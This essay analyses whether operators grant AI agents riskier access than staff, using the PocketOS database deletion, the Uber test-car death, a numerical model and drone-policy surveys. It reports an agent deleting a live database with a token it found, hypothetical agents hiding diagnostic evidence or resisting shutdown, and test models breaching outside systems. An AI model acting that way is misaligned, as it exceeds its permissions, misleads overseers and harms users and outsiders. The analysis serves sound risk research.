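# Do operators take bigger risks when an AI agent, rather than staff, absorbs failure?

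## What moral hazard means when an AI agent does the work

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the consequences of failure. The idea comes from insurance, where a person with full cover has less reason to prevent a loss. A similar worry applies now that companies hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that don't just answer questions but also act on someone's behalf using software tools or accounts. A company may take bigger risks with an agent than it would with an employee, and other people may bear some of the harm when the agent fails.

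Suppose a manager at an online shop wants to merge duplicate customer records in the live database, which the website uses to process orders. A new employee offers to do it. The manager refuses, or agrees only if the employee works on a copy and a colleague checks each change. A month later the same manager connects an AI agent to the live database, gives it permission to edit and delete records, and leaves it running overnight.

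The shop is the operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and decides what it may do. The manager, acting for the shop, has set the agent's permission scope, meaning the systems, data and actions it may use, and for how long. Security engineers would object that the password breaks the rule of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its current task needs. If nobody cancels the password in the morning, it becomes standing access, which stays in force between tasks until someone removes it. The manager has probably also switched on auto-approve, which lets an agent act without asking a person to confirm each step. This can be reasonable, because people who see many confirmation requests tend to start confirming them unread, a habit known as approval fatigue, and the requests then provide very little protection.

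Agents with this kind of access already exist. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, traces past incidents to agents that could take irreversible actions, such as sending emails, running code and changing databases.

### What an agent can absorb

Now suppose the agent merges the wrong records and deletes the originals. It can't be injured, lose wages or damage its career, so it can absorb the failure only in a limited sense. Customers lose their order histories, engineers spend the weekend restoring a backup, and the shop refunds orders it can no longer trace. The customers' loss is an outside loss, meaning the part of a failure's harm that falls on people other than the operator and its staff. If the new employee had made the same mistake, these losses would also have occurred, but the employee would have been reprimanded or dismissed as well.

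That missing item is a benefit, and a decent employer should be glad of it. But the fear of dismissal also made employees more careful. Someone on probation will usually stop and ask before running a delete command on live data. Any caution an agent has comes from its training and settings, and auto-approve removes a good deal of it.

Contracts and law determine how the remaining losses are divided among the operator, staff and outsiders, but a company's own accounts can easily miss part of them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models a firm that chooses between people and AI by comparing "risk-adjusted" costs, meaning the price of the work plus an allowance for failure. That allowance can reflect how likely a failure is, how much it would cost, how visible the error would be and how far others would hold the firm responsible. The last two factors describe how much of the loss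 comes back to the firm, which loses little from an error that nobody traces to it, even if its customers lose a lot. In the model's simplest case, with one task and no constraints, the firm gives the entire task to whichever worker has the lowest risk-adjusted cost. Understating outsiders' losses by a fairly small amount could therefore move a whole job from staff to an agent.

### Four reasons for being bolder

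At least four reasons could lead to the same overnight run, and an observer who saw only the permission settings could not tell them apart. None of this therefore establishes that the manager is exploiting the customers.

An operator may take bigger risks with an agent because less is at stake. A fire service can reasonably send a robot into a burning building when the risk would be too high for a firefighter. This argument applies only partly to the shop's manager. The employee's job is no longer at risk, but the customer records are as exposed as before. The argument would be much stronger if the agent were working on a copy of the records.

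Moral hazard arises when a loss stays the same size but other people carry more of it. The standard example is a driver whose car insurance has no deductible, the amount a policyholder must pay towards each claim. Such a driver has little financial reason to worry about scratches or backing into poles. The effect is hard to measure because drivers who expect to crash may buy more cover. Weisburd's *Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts* (2015) addresses this with data from Israel, where employers often provide car insurance as a benefit and so determine the cover. In one insurer's data for 2001 to 2008, the employer's cover lowered a driver's cost of an accident by $235 on average. Each $100 reduction in that cost raised the probability of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, or about a tenth of the average rate of 16.3 percent.

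A third possibility is that the manager expects nothing to go wrong. Risk compensation means behaving less carefully because a safeguard or a more reliable tool makes the activity feel safer, even when you would bear the consequences yourself. The best-known form is the Peltzman effect, named after the economist Sam Peltzman. He argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to compulsory safety devices by driving less carefully, which cancelled practically all of the expected saving in lives. If that were right, seat-belt laws should lead to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, who are exposed to the careless driving but not protected by the belts.

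Later evidence has mostly gone against the strong version. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) compared US states from 1983 to 2019. Deaths among people inside vehicles fell by 5 to 9 percent where the law let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a seat belt. The study found little evidence that deaths among people outside vehicles rose, although a few specifications do show an increase, including some that give populous states more weight. Risk compensation may still happen, but we shouldn't assume that it cancels the benefit of a safeguard, including a backup or an undo button.

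Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, want agents to have better undo functions, but they warn that developers will then be tempted to let agents act on weaker evidence of what users want. Asking the user causes friction, they argue, and mistakes seem nearly harmless if software can easily reverse them. In their example of a loss that undo can't reverse, a user's agent pays a deposit on a rental flat. The letting agency's agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification, and a security monitor correctly stops the process, so the user loses the deposit.

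Bhatia and Neuman treat moral hazard and risk compensation as the same effect, but anyone setting permissions needs to separate them because they have different remedies. If a developer accepts more errors because someone else bears the losses, the remedy is to make the developer liable for them. Liability would change nothing before the first failure if the developer simply overestimates the undo function, so that developer needs to see how often it fails. Bhatia and Neuman also state that the moral hazard they describe is a hypothesis they have not measured in working systems.

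Finally, responsibility may feel shared because the vendor built the agent, the IT department approved it, and the agent picked the command. A manager can feel only partly answerable for the result even if the shop will pay for all of it. This differs from moral hazard because the feeling of blame can shift without any change in who pays. Laboratory experiments on delegation can examine this possibility directly.

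| Reason for the wider access | What differs from the employee's case | What should narrow the access again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less at stake | The total loss if the job fails | Nothing, if the loss really is smaller |
| Others pay (moral hazard) | The operator's share of the loss | Charging the operator for outside loss |
| The tool feels safe (risk compensation) | The operator's estimate of the chance of failure | Accurate failure rates |
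| Responsibility feels shared | Who the manager thinks will have to answer | Naming one person who answers for the agent |

More than one row can apply to the same manager on the same evening.

### Risk moved to other people, and risk "moved" to a machine

*On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy* (2020), by Morris, Maddalon and Miner, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, is the most direct attempt to apply moral hazard to autonomous machines. The paper divides moral hazard into two types.

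In Type 1, risk moves from one party to another when the owner of an autonomous system puts it into use without accepting full responsibility for what it does wrong. Morris and colleagues give the example of a student who buys a drone to film a parade. The seller has more or less guaranteed that the drone is safe, without disclosing that it tends to lose navigation, and it falls on the head of the band's flute player. They regard this as ordinary moral hazard, familiar from other industries and usually addressed through policy and liability. They add that an "as is" sale involves no moral hazard, because the seller discloses the known defects and disclaims responsibility in advance, so the buyer has taken on the risk.

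That exception is too broad. An "as is" sale settles matters between the seller and the buyer, but the flute player never agreed to it. A buyer who knows about the defect and still flies over the parade is risking someone else's safety. Likewise, a shop that accepts an agent vendor's disclaimer and then uses the agent on its customers' records is putting those customers at risk.

In Type 2, risk moves from people to the machine. People near an autonomous system watch it behave safely, come to trust it and take more risks. For example, a pedestrian steps out in front of self-driving cars because they always brake. A driver in Arizona, tired of waiting behind an over-cautious Waymo car at an intersection, illegally drives around it. Morris and colleagues look for remedies in the machine's design, such as making the car a little less cautious, and in teaching people what it can and cannot do.

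Type 2 is a real pattern, but on the definitions used here most of it is risk compensation. The pedestrian's estimate of the danger has changed, but the pedestrian is still hit if the car fails to brake. None of the loss has moved to the car, which cannot bear any.

### The Uber test-car death

The NASA paper's main real-world case is a death in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. Accident investigators call this employee the "vehicle operator", but "safety driver" is clearer here because this report uses "operator" to mean whoever deploys the system and sets its limits, which in this case was Uber.

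The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the trip in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout, and while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put it. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as one. The safety driver looked up about one second before the collision and was unhurt.

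The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They called the long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", in which people monitor an automated system less carefully because it rarely fails. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

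Morris and colleagues object to the NTSB's account, which they read as implying that the safety driver cared more about television than about human life. They suggest instead that she had shifted the safety risk to the automation, which had performed so well that she felt insured against loss and free to look elsewhere.

The two accounts are closer than they sound. The NTSB made no claim about what the driver cared about, and it cited research showing that people get worse at catching a system's failures as the failures get rarer, which is nearly the mechanism the NASA paper proposes. The NASA paper mainly adds the label of moral hazard, which fits her badly because nobody had insured her. Uber's policy made phone use at the wheel a dismissal offence, and the company had dismissed nine safety drivers for breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Only the physical danger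 fell on someone else, since the pedestrian was outside the car and the driver was inside it. Still, the simplest reading is that she thought a crash was very unlikely.

Moral hazard is easier to suspect in the company's decisions. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which it said let it run more cars. It also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. These choices let Uber test faster and on a larger scale, while people crossing the road bore part of the added risk.

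Even so, the case does not establish moral hazard, because Uber had other reasons for both changes: a new tablet had simplified the second person's job, and the Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Managers who believed the cars were safe enough could have made the same choices without considering who would bear the consequences of a crash. Uber also bore some of those consequences, since Arizona suspended its testing and the company closed its Tempe operation. Morris and colleagues call their paper "speculative in nature", and a single crash with several possible explanations does not make it less speculative.

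### A comparison that could answer the question

Better evidence would come from giving operators the same task with the same stakes and changing only whether an employee or an agent does it. The shop's manager would decide on access to the same live database, with the same backups, customers and known error rate, once for an employee and once for an agent. The study would record how much access the manager grants, how long it lasts, how many steps need a person's confirmation, and whether the manager attempts a riskier version of the job. Only the employee can be dismissed, and that difference alone might justify giving the agent slightly wider access.

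Comparing how many agents and how many employees can delete records would not establish moral hazard, because agents may get different jobs or work on copies of the records. Companies that adopt agents early may also have been more willing to take risks already, just as drivers who expect to crash may buy more insurance.

A difference between the agent and employee cases would show that the delegate matters, but not why. Testing for moral hazard also requires keeping the agent and varying who pays for the outside loss. If the manager reduces the agent's access after learning that the shop must compensate every affected customer, then the earlier access depended partly on the customers paying.

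## Working out who pays when an agent fails

To change who bears the losses from a failure, you first have to know who bears them now. A simple way to find out is to list every loss one possible failure would cause and sort the losses into columns for the operator, staff and outsiders. The table needs one row for an employee doing the task and another for an agent doing it.

For the online shop's failed merge, the list looks like this.

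| Who does the merge | Operator (the shop) | Staff | Outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new employee | Refunds, overtime for restoring the backup, lost sales, perhaps hiring a replacement | A reprimand or a lost job for the employee, a ruined weekend for the engineers | Lost order histories, late or missing refunds |
| An AI agent | Refunds, overtime for restoring the backup, lost sales | A ruined weekend for the engineers | Lost order histories, late or missing refunds |

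Each loss belongs to whoever still bears it after any compensation. If the shop refunds a $40 order a week late, the shop loses the $40 and the customer loses the week. This rule helps avoid counting a refund twice, or assuming that customers lose nothing because the terms of service promise them their money back.

A table of who pays needs no column for the agent, because the agent owns nothing it could lose. Air Canada in effect tried to shift liability to its chatbot by arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the case.

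Each new task needs a new list of who bears the losses, even if the agent stays the same. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which works out how insurers could price agents' mistakes, argues that one model can be harmless in a test environment, costly when it moves a live business system, and catastrophic in a regulated financial process. For some tasks, outsiders bear almost none of the loss. An agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The person using the agent bore nearly all of that loss, so moral hazard is a poor explanation for running it.

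The staff column is rarely empty, because people often keep working beside the agent. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of agents causing trouble in real jobs. Where the agent did the task alone, the scenarios mostly described operational failures and financial losses for the organisation. Where it supported a worker, they mostly described harm to the worker, such as fading skills. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of the scenarios for their own jobs at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The scenarios are therefore a useful checklist for filling in the columns, but they don't show how often these problems occur.

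### What staff supply besides labour

Almost the only difference between the two rows of the shop's table is that one includes a lost job. But the fear of losing that job also makes the failure less likely.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer and can change the settings and resubmit the job. A proper fix may be hard to find, but the agent could easily make the run finish, for example by accepting larger numerical errors or dropping the diagnostic check that revealed the problem. Either would complete the task while hiding evidence that the scientists need. A human scientist could take the same shortcuts, but would know that the institution might find out and that their career could suffer. The agent has no career, and although engineers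 can retrain, restrict or shut it down afterwards, none of this gives it a personal stake when it chooses what to do.

DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. It can persist even when a model has had good alignment training (training to behave as people intend) and the law makes the company pay for all the harm. DeBardeleben partly agrees with the objection that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and that we hold the companies that build and use it responsible. But he argues that a company's liability has to lead to limits and checks before the agent acts, because otherwise it "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact".

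Staff can also refuse to carry out a reckless plan. A manager needs at least one willing employee, and can learn something about the plan from a refusal. Agents refuse some requests too, but their refusals come from training and instructions, and an operator that finds them inconvenient can often rewrite the instructions or switch to another model. An experienced engineer is harder to persuade or replace, although a company can hire a more compliant one.

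Staff also report danger, partly because they are exposed to it. An employee who nearly wipes the order table may warn the next person, complain to a manager or go to a regulator. After the same near miss, an agent may leave only a log entry, which helps only if someone reads it.

It's hard to say how much weight this deserves, because DeBardeleben offers an argument rather than measurements. He also doesn't claim that people are more reliable than machines. The risk of dismissal didn't stop Uber's safety driver in Tempe from using her phone, and frightened staff may hide their mistakes. A good agent with nothing to lose could well make fewer errors than a nervous employee. But the shop's sense of how often merges go wrong comes from years when people did them and stopped if something looked odd, so someone approving access for an agent may be relying on a record that doesn't apply to it.

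Some writers want to give agents something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that sanctions could deter AI systems that owned property, just as they deter people and companies. It also acknowledges that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and carry on under new credentials. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) raises the same problem for reputation, which may not deter an agent if whoever controls it can easily give it a new identity. The shop's agent is an easier case, since customers know whose it is and will complain to the shop.

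*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence from a simulated society in which AI agents could be sanctioned for crimes. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. These results come almost entirely from one agent, and Anchor had a profile that included creating conflict, so it reasoned about a report against it as more conflict rather than as a setback. A person whose job was to start fights might react the same way.

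Even sanctions that worked on an agent could backfire. DeBardeleben warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority. For now, any deterrent has to act on the operator, so it matters how much of the loss from a failure the operator pays.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. An AI agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

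The most detailed account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate version of the software for testing changes, when it hit a problem with login credentials. Without asking anyone, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It did this using an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, which it had found in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation.

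Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that PocketOS had created it only to add and remove web domains, that nothing warned the company it could also delete data, and that every Railway token had the same unlimited power. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that customers could create tokens for a single workspace or project, but this one covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. In both versions, a token that could delete everything was in a file on a PocketOS machine, and anyone or anything that found it could use it at any time.

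The accounts of the backups differ mainly because of when people wrote them. Crane first posted about 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup he could reach was three months old, because Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups inside the volume. Someone who read only that post would think that three months of bookings were permanently lost. Railway also kept separate "disaster backups" at another site, although the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced on the Sunday that the data was back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that his team had restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane.

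The list below takes the recovery into account. The second row is hypothetical.

| Who deletes the database | Operator (PocketOS) | Staff | Outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent (what happened) | No current records from Friday to Sunday, emergency repairs, legal advice, damaged trust | Extra work, but no reported dismissal | Rental firms rebuilt bookings by hand and couldn't tell who was arriving to collect a car. Railway's staff had to recover the data |
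| An engineer | The same, and perhaps the cost of hiring a new engineer | Extra work and blame, possibly dismissal | The same |

If PocketOS gave the rental firms refunds or credit, it would take on part of their loss. Either way, the operator suffered too. Crane spent a whole day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and some of those customers had been with the company for five years.

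The rental firms suffered large losses, but the case doesn't show that PocketOS took bigger risks because those losses fell on others. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected", which sounds more like risk compensation. He had written safety rules for the agent and was paying for what he considered the best model available. Having to pay more of the rental firms' losses would probably not have made him look for a danger he didn't know about.

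Abdelwahab suggests that a human would have behaved differently. He writes that people know the difference between staging and live systems, and that they stop and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake, whereas agents tend to keep going. Railway had just carried out the agent's command, so it had an interest in blaming the agent. Engineers also delete live databases by accident, but one who had to search unrelated files for a password would have had some time to reconsider.

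Outsiders may also have no dealings with the operator. During security tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two victims the company had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. An operator counting outsiders' losses is likely to miss losses of this kind.

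### A model with numbers

With numbers in the columns, we can work out how much access an operator would grant. The amounts here are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

Let *a* be a score for how broad the access is. Access of *a* earns the operator 20*a*. The probability of failure is *a*²/1000, so doubling the access makes failure four times as likely. A failure costs the operator and outsiders 1,000 each. If staff do the work, a failure also costs them 500 in injuries, lost earnings or damaged careers. The operator ends up paying that 500 too, through higher wages for riskier work and compensation for staff who are harmed.

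Whoever bears a loss of *L* can expect to gain

20*a* − (*a*²/1000) × *L*.

One more point of access earns 20 and adds about *aL*/500 to the expected loss. Adding more access is profitable until these are equal, at *a* = 10,000/*L*.

The operator stands to lose 1,500 with staff and picks 6.67, but it stands to lose only 1,000 with an agent and picks 10. Someone who counted everybody's losses would use 2,500 for staff and pick 4, and would use 2,000 for an agent and pick 5.

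| Who does the work, and who chooses | Access | Chance of failure | Operator's expected gain | Outsiders' expected loss | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff, operator's choice | 6.67 | 4.4% | 67 | 44 | 22 |
| Staff, best for everyone | 4 | 1.6% | 56 | 16 | 40 |
| Agent, operator's choice | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Agent, best for everyone | 5 | 2.5% | 75 | 25 | 50 |

Some extra risk is justified because a failure no longer harms staff. But this raises the best level of access by only 1 point, while the operator raises actual access by 3.33 points. The operator was also already giving staff too much access, so the best level for the agent is lower than the level staff actually had.

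The problem here is the additional access, not the use of an agent. If the operator replaced its staff with an agent and left the access at 6.67, total value would double from about 22 to 44. The additional access then reduces it to zero. The company would still see this as a success, since its own expected gain rises from 67 to 100.

Outsiders still lose 1,000 in a failure, but they are worse off because failures are now more than twice as likely. Having to pay 500 for harm to staff had made the operator more careful, and customers benefited from that care even though no one had planned it.

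Suppose the vendor releases a better agent that halves the probability of failure at every level of access. The operator responds by granting 20 points of access instead of 10, and the chance of failure doubles from 10 to 20 percent. Outsiders' expected loss rises from 100 to 200, even though the agent has improved.

Moral hazard explains only part of this. An operator that paid for all the losses would also give a better agent more access, raising it from 5 points to 10, and the chance of failure would double from 2.5 to 5 percent, but total value would rise from 50 to 100. With the operator that ignores outsiders, total value stays at zero, so society gains nothing from the better agent.

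These results depend on the curves, which were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. If access beyond 10 points earned nothing, because the job didn't need it, the operator would stay at 10 and the better agent would cut the chance of failure to 5 percent. If each doubling of access earned the same amount, the operator would widen access just enough to leave the chance of failure unchanged. So whether a more reliable agent protects customers depends a lot on whether the operator can still profit by granting more access.

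The model also assumes that an agent fails as often as staff with the same access, which leaves out the caution, refusals and warnings that staff provide. Suppose the agent fails twice as often. An operator that knew this would cut the access to 5. An operator that still believed the old failure rate would grant 10 and face a 20 percent chance of failure. On average it would gain nothing, instead of the 100 it expected, and outsiders would lose 200.

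### If nobody compensated the staff

Employers don't always compensate staff for their losses. Suppose staff bear the whole 500 themselves. The operator then has 1,000 at stake whether staff or an agent does the work, and picks 10 in both cases. Total value is −50 with staff and 0 with an agent.

Replacing the staff is an improvement here because outsiders are no worse off and it removes an older moral hazard, in which the operator took risks at its employees' expense. In an intermediate case, an operator that covers half of its staff's losses picks 8 with staff and 10 with an agent.

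Other things equal, access should therefore widen most at the companies that had compensated their staff best for harm, because they lose the most incentive to be careful. A company that had always left its staff to bear the harm would behave much as before.

The kind of work matters too. Employers often pay at least something towards physical injuries, but a new employee at an online shop probably gets no extra pay for the risk that a bad merge will cost them their job. So operators may already have been ignoring most of their office staff's losses. If so, replacing those staff with agents would change the operator's costs very little, and losing their caution and willingness to object could matter more.

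### When the operator cannot pay

Increasing an operator's liability does little if the operator can't pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed cases where a court orders someone to pay more than they have. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so a firm with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

Shavell concluded that a firm with too few assets to cover the harm it might cause may take on risky activities that it would otherwise avoid, and may take too little care in carrying them out. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on making it safe. In Shavell's model, if firms are liable for every accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and above that level, care increases with assets.

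The same thing happens with the numbers used above. Suppose the operator owns 1,000, so that a failure already takes everything it has. A rule that also made it pay for the outsiders' 1,000 would have no effect, and it would go on granting the agent 10 points of access. If it owned only 500, it would grant 20 points even under full liability, and the chance of failure would be 40 percent. (This ignores the money earned from the job itself, which creditors could also claim.)

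AI agents could make this more common, because they let a firm with few staff and little money serve a very large number of people. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to companies that sell AI legal help. Many of these companies are young and have limited funds, so they probably don't take full account of the harm they could do to users. Their contracts often limit their liability as well. Customers who chose AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer may also be unable to afford a lawsuit over its mistakes.

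*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on the most advanced AI systems, reports that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence that firms behave this way. A company that stores chemicals differs from one that runs software agents, but both can cause losses far larger than their assets.

Firms in this position also have little reason to insure themselves. If Shavell's firm with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have had to bear. This is one argument for compulsory insurance, one of the rules and charges that could make operators pay for more of the harm. Whoever approves an agent's access can at least compare the worst plausible loss with the assets and insurance of the company that would pay for it. If the loss is much larger, a promise in the contract to cover all damage isn't worth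 much.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more accepting of limits on what owners can lose. It proposes limited-liability companies for AI agents, and argues that existing law could still hold the owners liable in many cases where a human could have prevented the harm. It claims that holding the human accountable "supplies no deterrence" where prevention would have been impracticable. That claim overlooks the operator's choice of how much access to grant the agent. The operator in the model above can't prevent any particular mistake by its agent, but it grants only half as much access if it has to pay for all the losses and has the money to do so.

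## What happened when crews were taken out of aircraft

Armed forces were moving their people out of danger long before companies had AI agents. A drone, or remotely piloted aircraft, can do much of the work of a crewed aircraft while its pilot may be thousands of miles away. If an enemy shoots the drone down, the government loses a machine but no crew. In the model above, the operator gave an agent more access than staff because a failure no longer hurt staff. If the model is roughly right, we would expect governments to send drones on missions they consider too risky for a crew.

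Drones are only a partial match for AI agents. In the research below, people still flew the drones, and a commander could still discipline a pilot for a mistake. We can therefore learn from drones how operators behave when their staff no longer face injury or death, but much less about what happens when there is no employee who could be blamed or might refuse.

### The argument that drones create a moral hazard

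The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps are the best-known proponents of the argument that drones lead governments to launch risky operations more often. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) summarises their reasoning. Drones put foreign civilians in danger, but the country that flies them hardly feels the human toll of fighting because its own forces are safe, so risky operations look more attractive. In the past, a government that wanted to kill someone abroad usually had to risk its own soldiers, and the public might turn against it if the enemy killed or captured them. Kaag and Kreps extend the argument to voters, who may support a war with doubtful prospects because it seems almost free of risk.

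They also suggest, in a passage from their New York Times post quoted in Foreign Policy in Focus, that an accurate weapon can make policymakers careless about whom to target, because terms such as "contingent threat" remain extremely vague.

Walsh and Schulzke define moral hazard as a temptation to take bigger risks because the consequences of failure are small. Their definition is broader than the one used here, because it also includes the extra risk that is justified once no crew can die.

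The philosopher Toby Ord (2014) points out in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria* that ambulances and blood transfusions also save soldiers' lives. If expecting fewer deaths makes a side more willing to fight, battlefield medicine could lead to more wars, just as drones could. Ord still thinks the argument is a good one, but he worries that people only look for such effects when a technology already seems sinister. Nobody would conclude that armies should stop treating the wounded, though, so the argument can't settle on its own whether drones do more harm than good. We also need to know how much bolder drones make people.

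### Asking the public about unnecessary attacks

Walsh and Schulzke found that critics of drones had mostly borrowed the moral hazard argument from other fields without testing it, so they ran an experiment. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read a news story about an American plan to help Iraqi troops defend an important bridge from militants.

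The story came in six versions. The attack would be by a drone, a crewed aircraft or ground troops, and the alternatives to it were either good or bad. These alternatives included dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops and flying in more Iraqi troops. The US defense secretary called the decision easy in the "bad" versions, because the alternatives were unlikely to work, and difficult in the "good" versions, because they were likely to work. Readers then said whether they opposed or supported the attack, and whether they did so strongly or somewhat.

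Earlier experiments by Aaron Hoffman and colleagues had found that people support force less when they learn of a workable alternative. One reason is that soldiers might die for something a safer plan could achieve. Walsh and Schulzke therefore reasoned that, if moral hazard was at work, people who read about a drone strike would be indifferent to the alternatives, since the strike would put no American at risk. Good alternatives would matter more to people who read about crewed aircraft, and most to those who read about ground troops.

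| Attack carried out by | Respondents | Effect of good alternatives (coefficient) | Standard error | Fall in the odds of giving a more supportive answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone | 381 | −0.666 | 0.200 | 49% |
| Crewed aircraft | 387 | −0.462 | 0.193 | 37% |
| Ground troops | 379 | −0.791 | 0.199 | 55% |

Reading about good alternatives to the attack made people in all three groups between 10 and 20 percent less likely to support it, and the effect was statistically significant in each group. The effect was smallest for crewed aircraft, whereas the moral hazard theory predicts that it would be smallest for drones. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones do not appear to create a moral hazard, at least among the American public.

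The experiment rules out complete indifference to alternatives, but that would be an extreme effect of moral hazard. A drone strike still costs money and can fail or kill civilians, so even someone who cared only about American interests would have reasons to prefer an airdrop of weapons. The operator in the earlier model took more risk with an agent but still cared about failure. A moderate moral hazard would make good alternatives matter somewhat less for drones than for ground troops. The gap between the drone and ground-troop coefficients is 0.125 in the predicted direction, with a standard error of roughly 0.28, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with a fairly large one.

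A second problem is that the coefficients can match even when more people would support an unnecessary attack if a drone carried it out. If drones raised support for every attack by the same amount, necessary or not, good alternatives would still reduce support equally for drones and ground troops.

Other experiments in the same book make this plausible. They found that drones modestly raise support for using force, mainly because American personnel are safe. People did not think drones were more likely to succeed. However, Walsh and Schulzke describe support in the bridge experiment as roughly the same for all three kinds of attack, which is evidence against a general increase in support from drones in that case. Their regressions don't test for such an increase, because each compares people who read about the same kind of attack.

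A later survey in *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) gives an example of such a bonus. It asked 1,609 American adults about a plan to destroy a hostile state's chemical weapons plant, varying who would carry out the mission and whether its chance of success was low or high. These are the shares who approved.

| Mission carried out by | Low chance of success | High chance of success |
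| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground troops | 15.6% | 53% |
| Crewed bomber | 20.3% | 61.3% |
| Drone | 40.1% | 77.1% |

Two and a half times as many people approved of a mission with poor prospects when it would use a drone as when it would use ground troops. But on the survey's five-point scale, a low chance of success cut average approval by 1.05 points for ground troops and 1.04 points for drones. A test like Walsh and Schulzke's would show almost no difference between the two, and a researcher using it might conclude that drones hadn't made anyone more reckless.

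This shows that people will accept a riskier plan when their own side has less to lose. A reader who saw only the bridge experiment could easily conclude the opposite. It still doesn't prove moral hazard, because if a mission will probably fail, it makes sense to prefer that it fails without killing soldiers.

### Officers deciding whether to launch

Members of the public don't launch missions, so neither survey directly measures how an operator would behave. The most useful evidence on that is a smaller survey in which Lin-Greenberg gave the chemical weapons scenario to 78 military officers at two US Air Force colleges. All of them read that the mission had a moderate chance of success and that the enemy had a 50 percent chance of attacking the American forces or aircraft involved. Each then advised for or against launching it.

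Of the 25 people who would have to send special operations troops, 2 (8 percent) said yes, compared with 8 of 26 (31 percent) for a crewed bomber and 17 of 27 (63 percent) for a drone. The groups were small, so the true figure for drones could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 80 percent. Even 43 percent is well above 28 percent, the top of the range for special operations troops.

This is close to the comparison proposed earlier for the online shop, where the job and the odds are the same but the delegate is different. The respondents' written reasons help explain the gap. Nine of the 27 in the drone group mentioned the low risk to American forces, and nobody in the other two groups did. One major wrote that a drone put no lives at stake, "at least until the enemy state responds", and might save lives in neighbouring countries. An officer who opposed sending a bomber suggested using a drone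 or a cruise missile instead.

Most of that reasoning is sensible. The survey didn't mention people living near the plant or vary who would bear the consequences if the mission went wrong, so it can't be used to determine whether the officers neglected outsiders. Some officers clearly did consider them. One lieutenant colonel worried that an unsuccessful attack could set off the use of chemical weapons it was meant to prevent. Ten of the 27 people in the drone group advised against launching.

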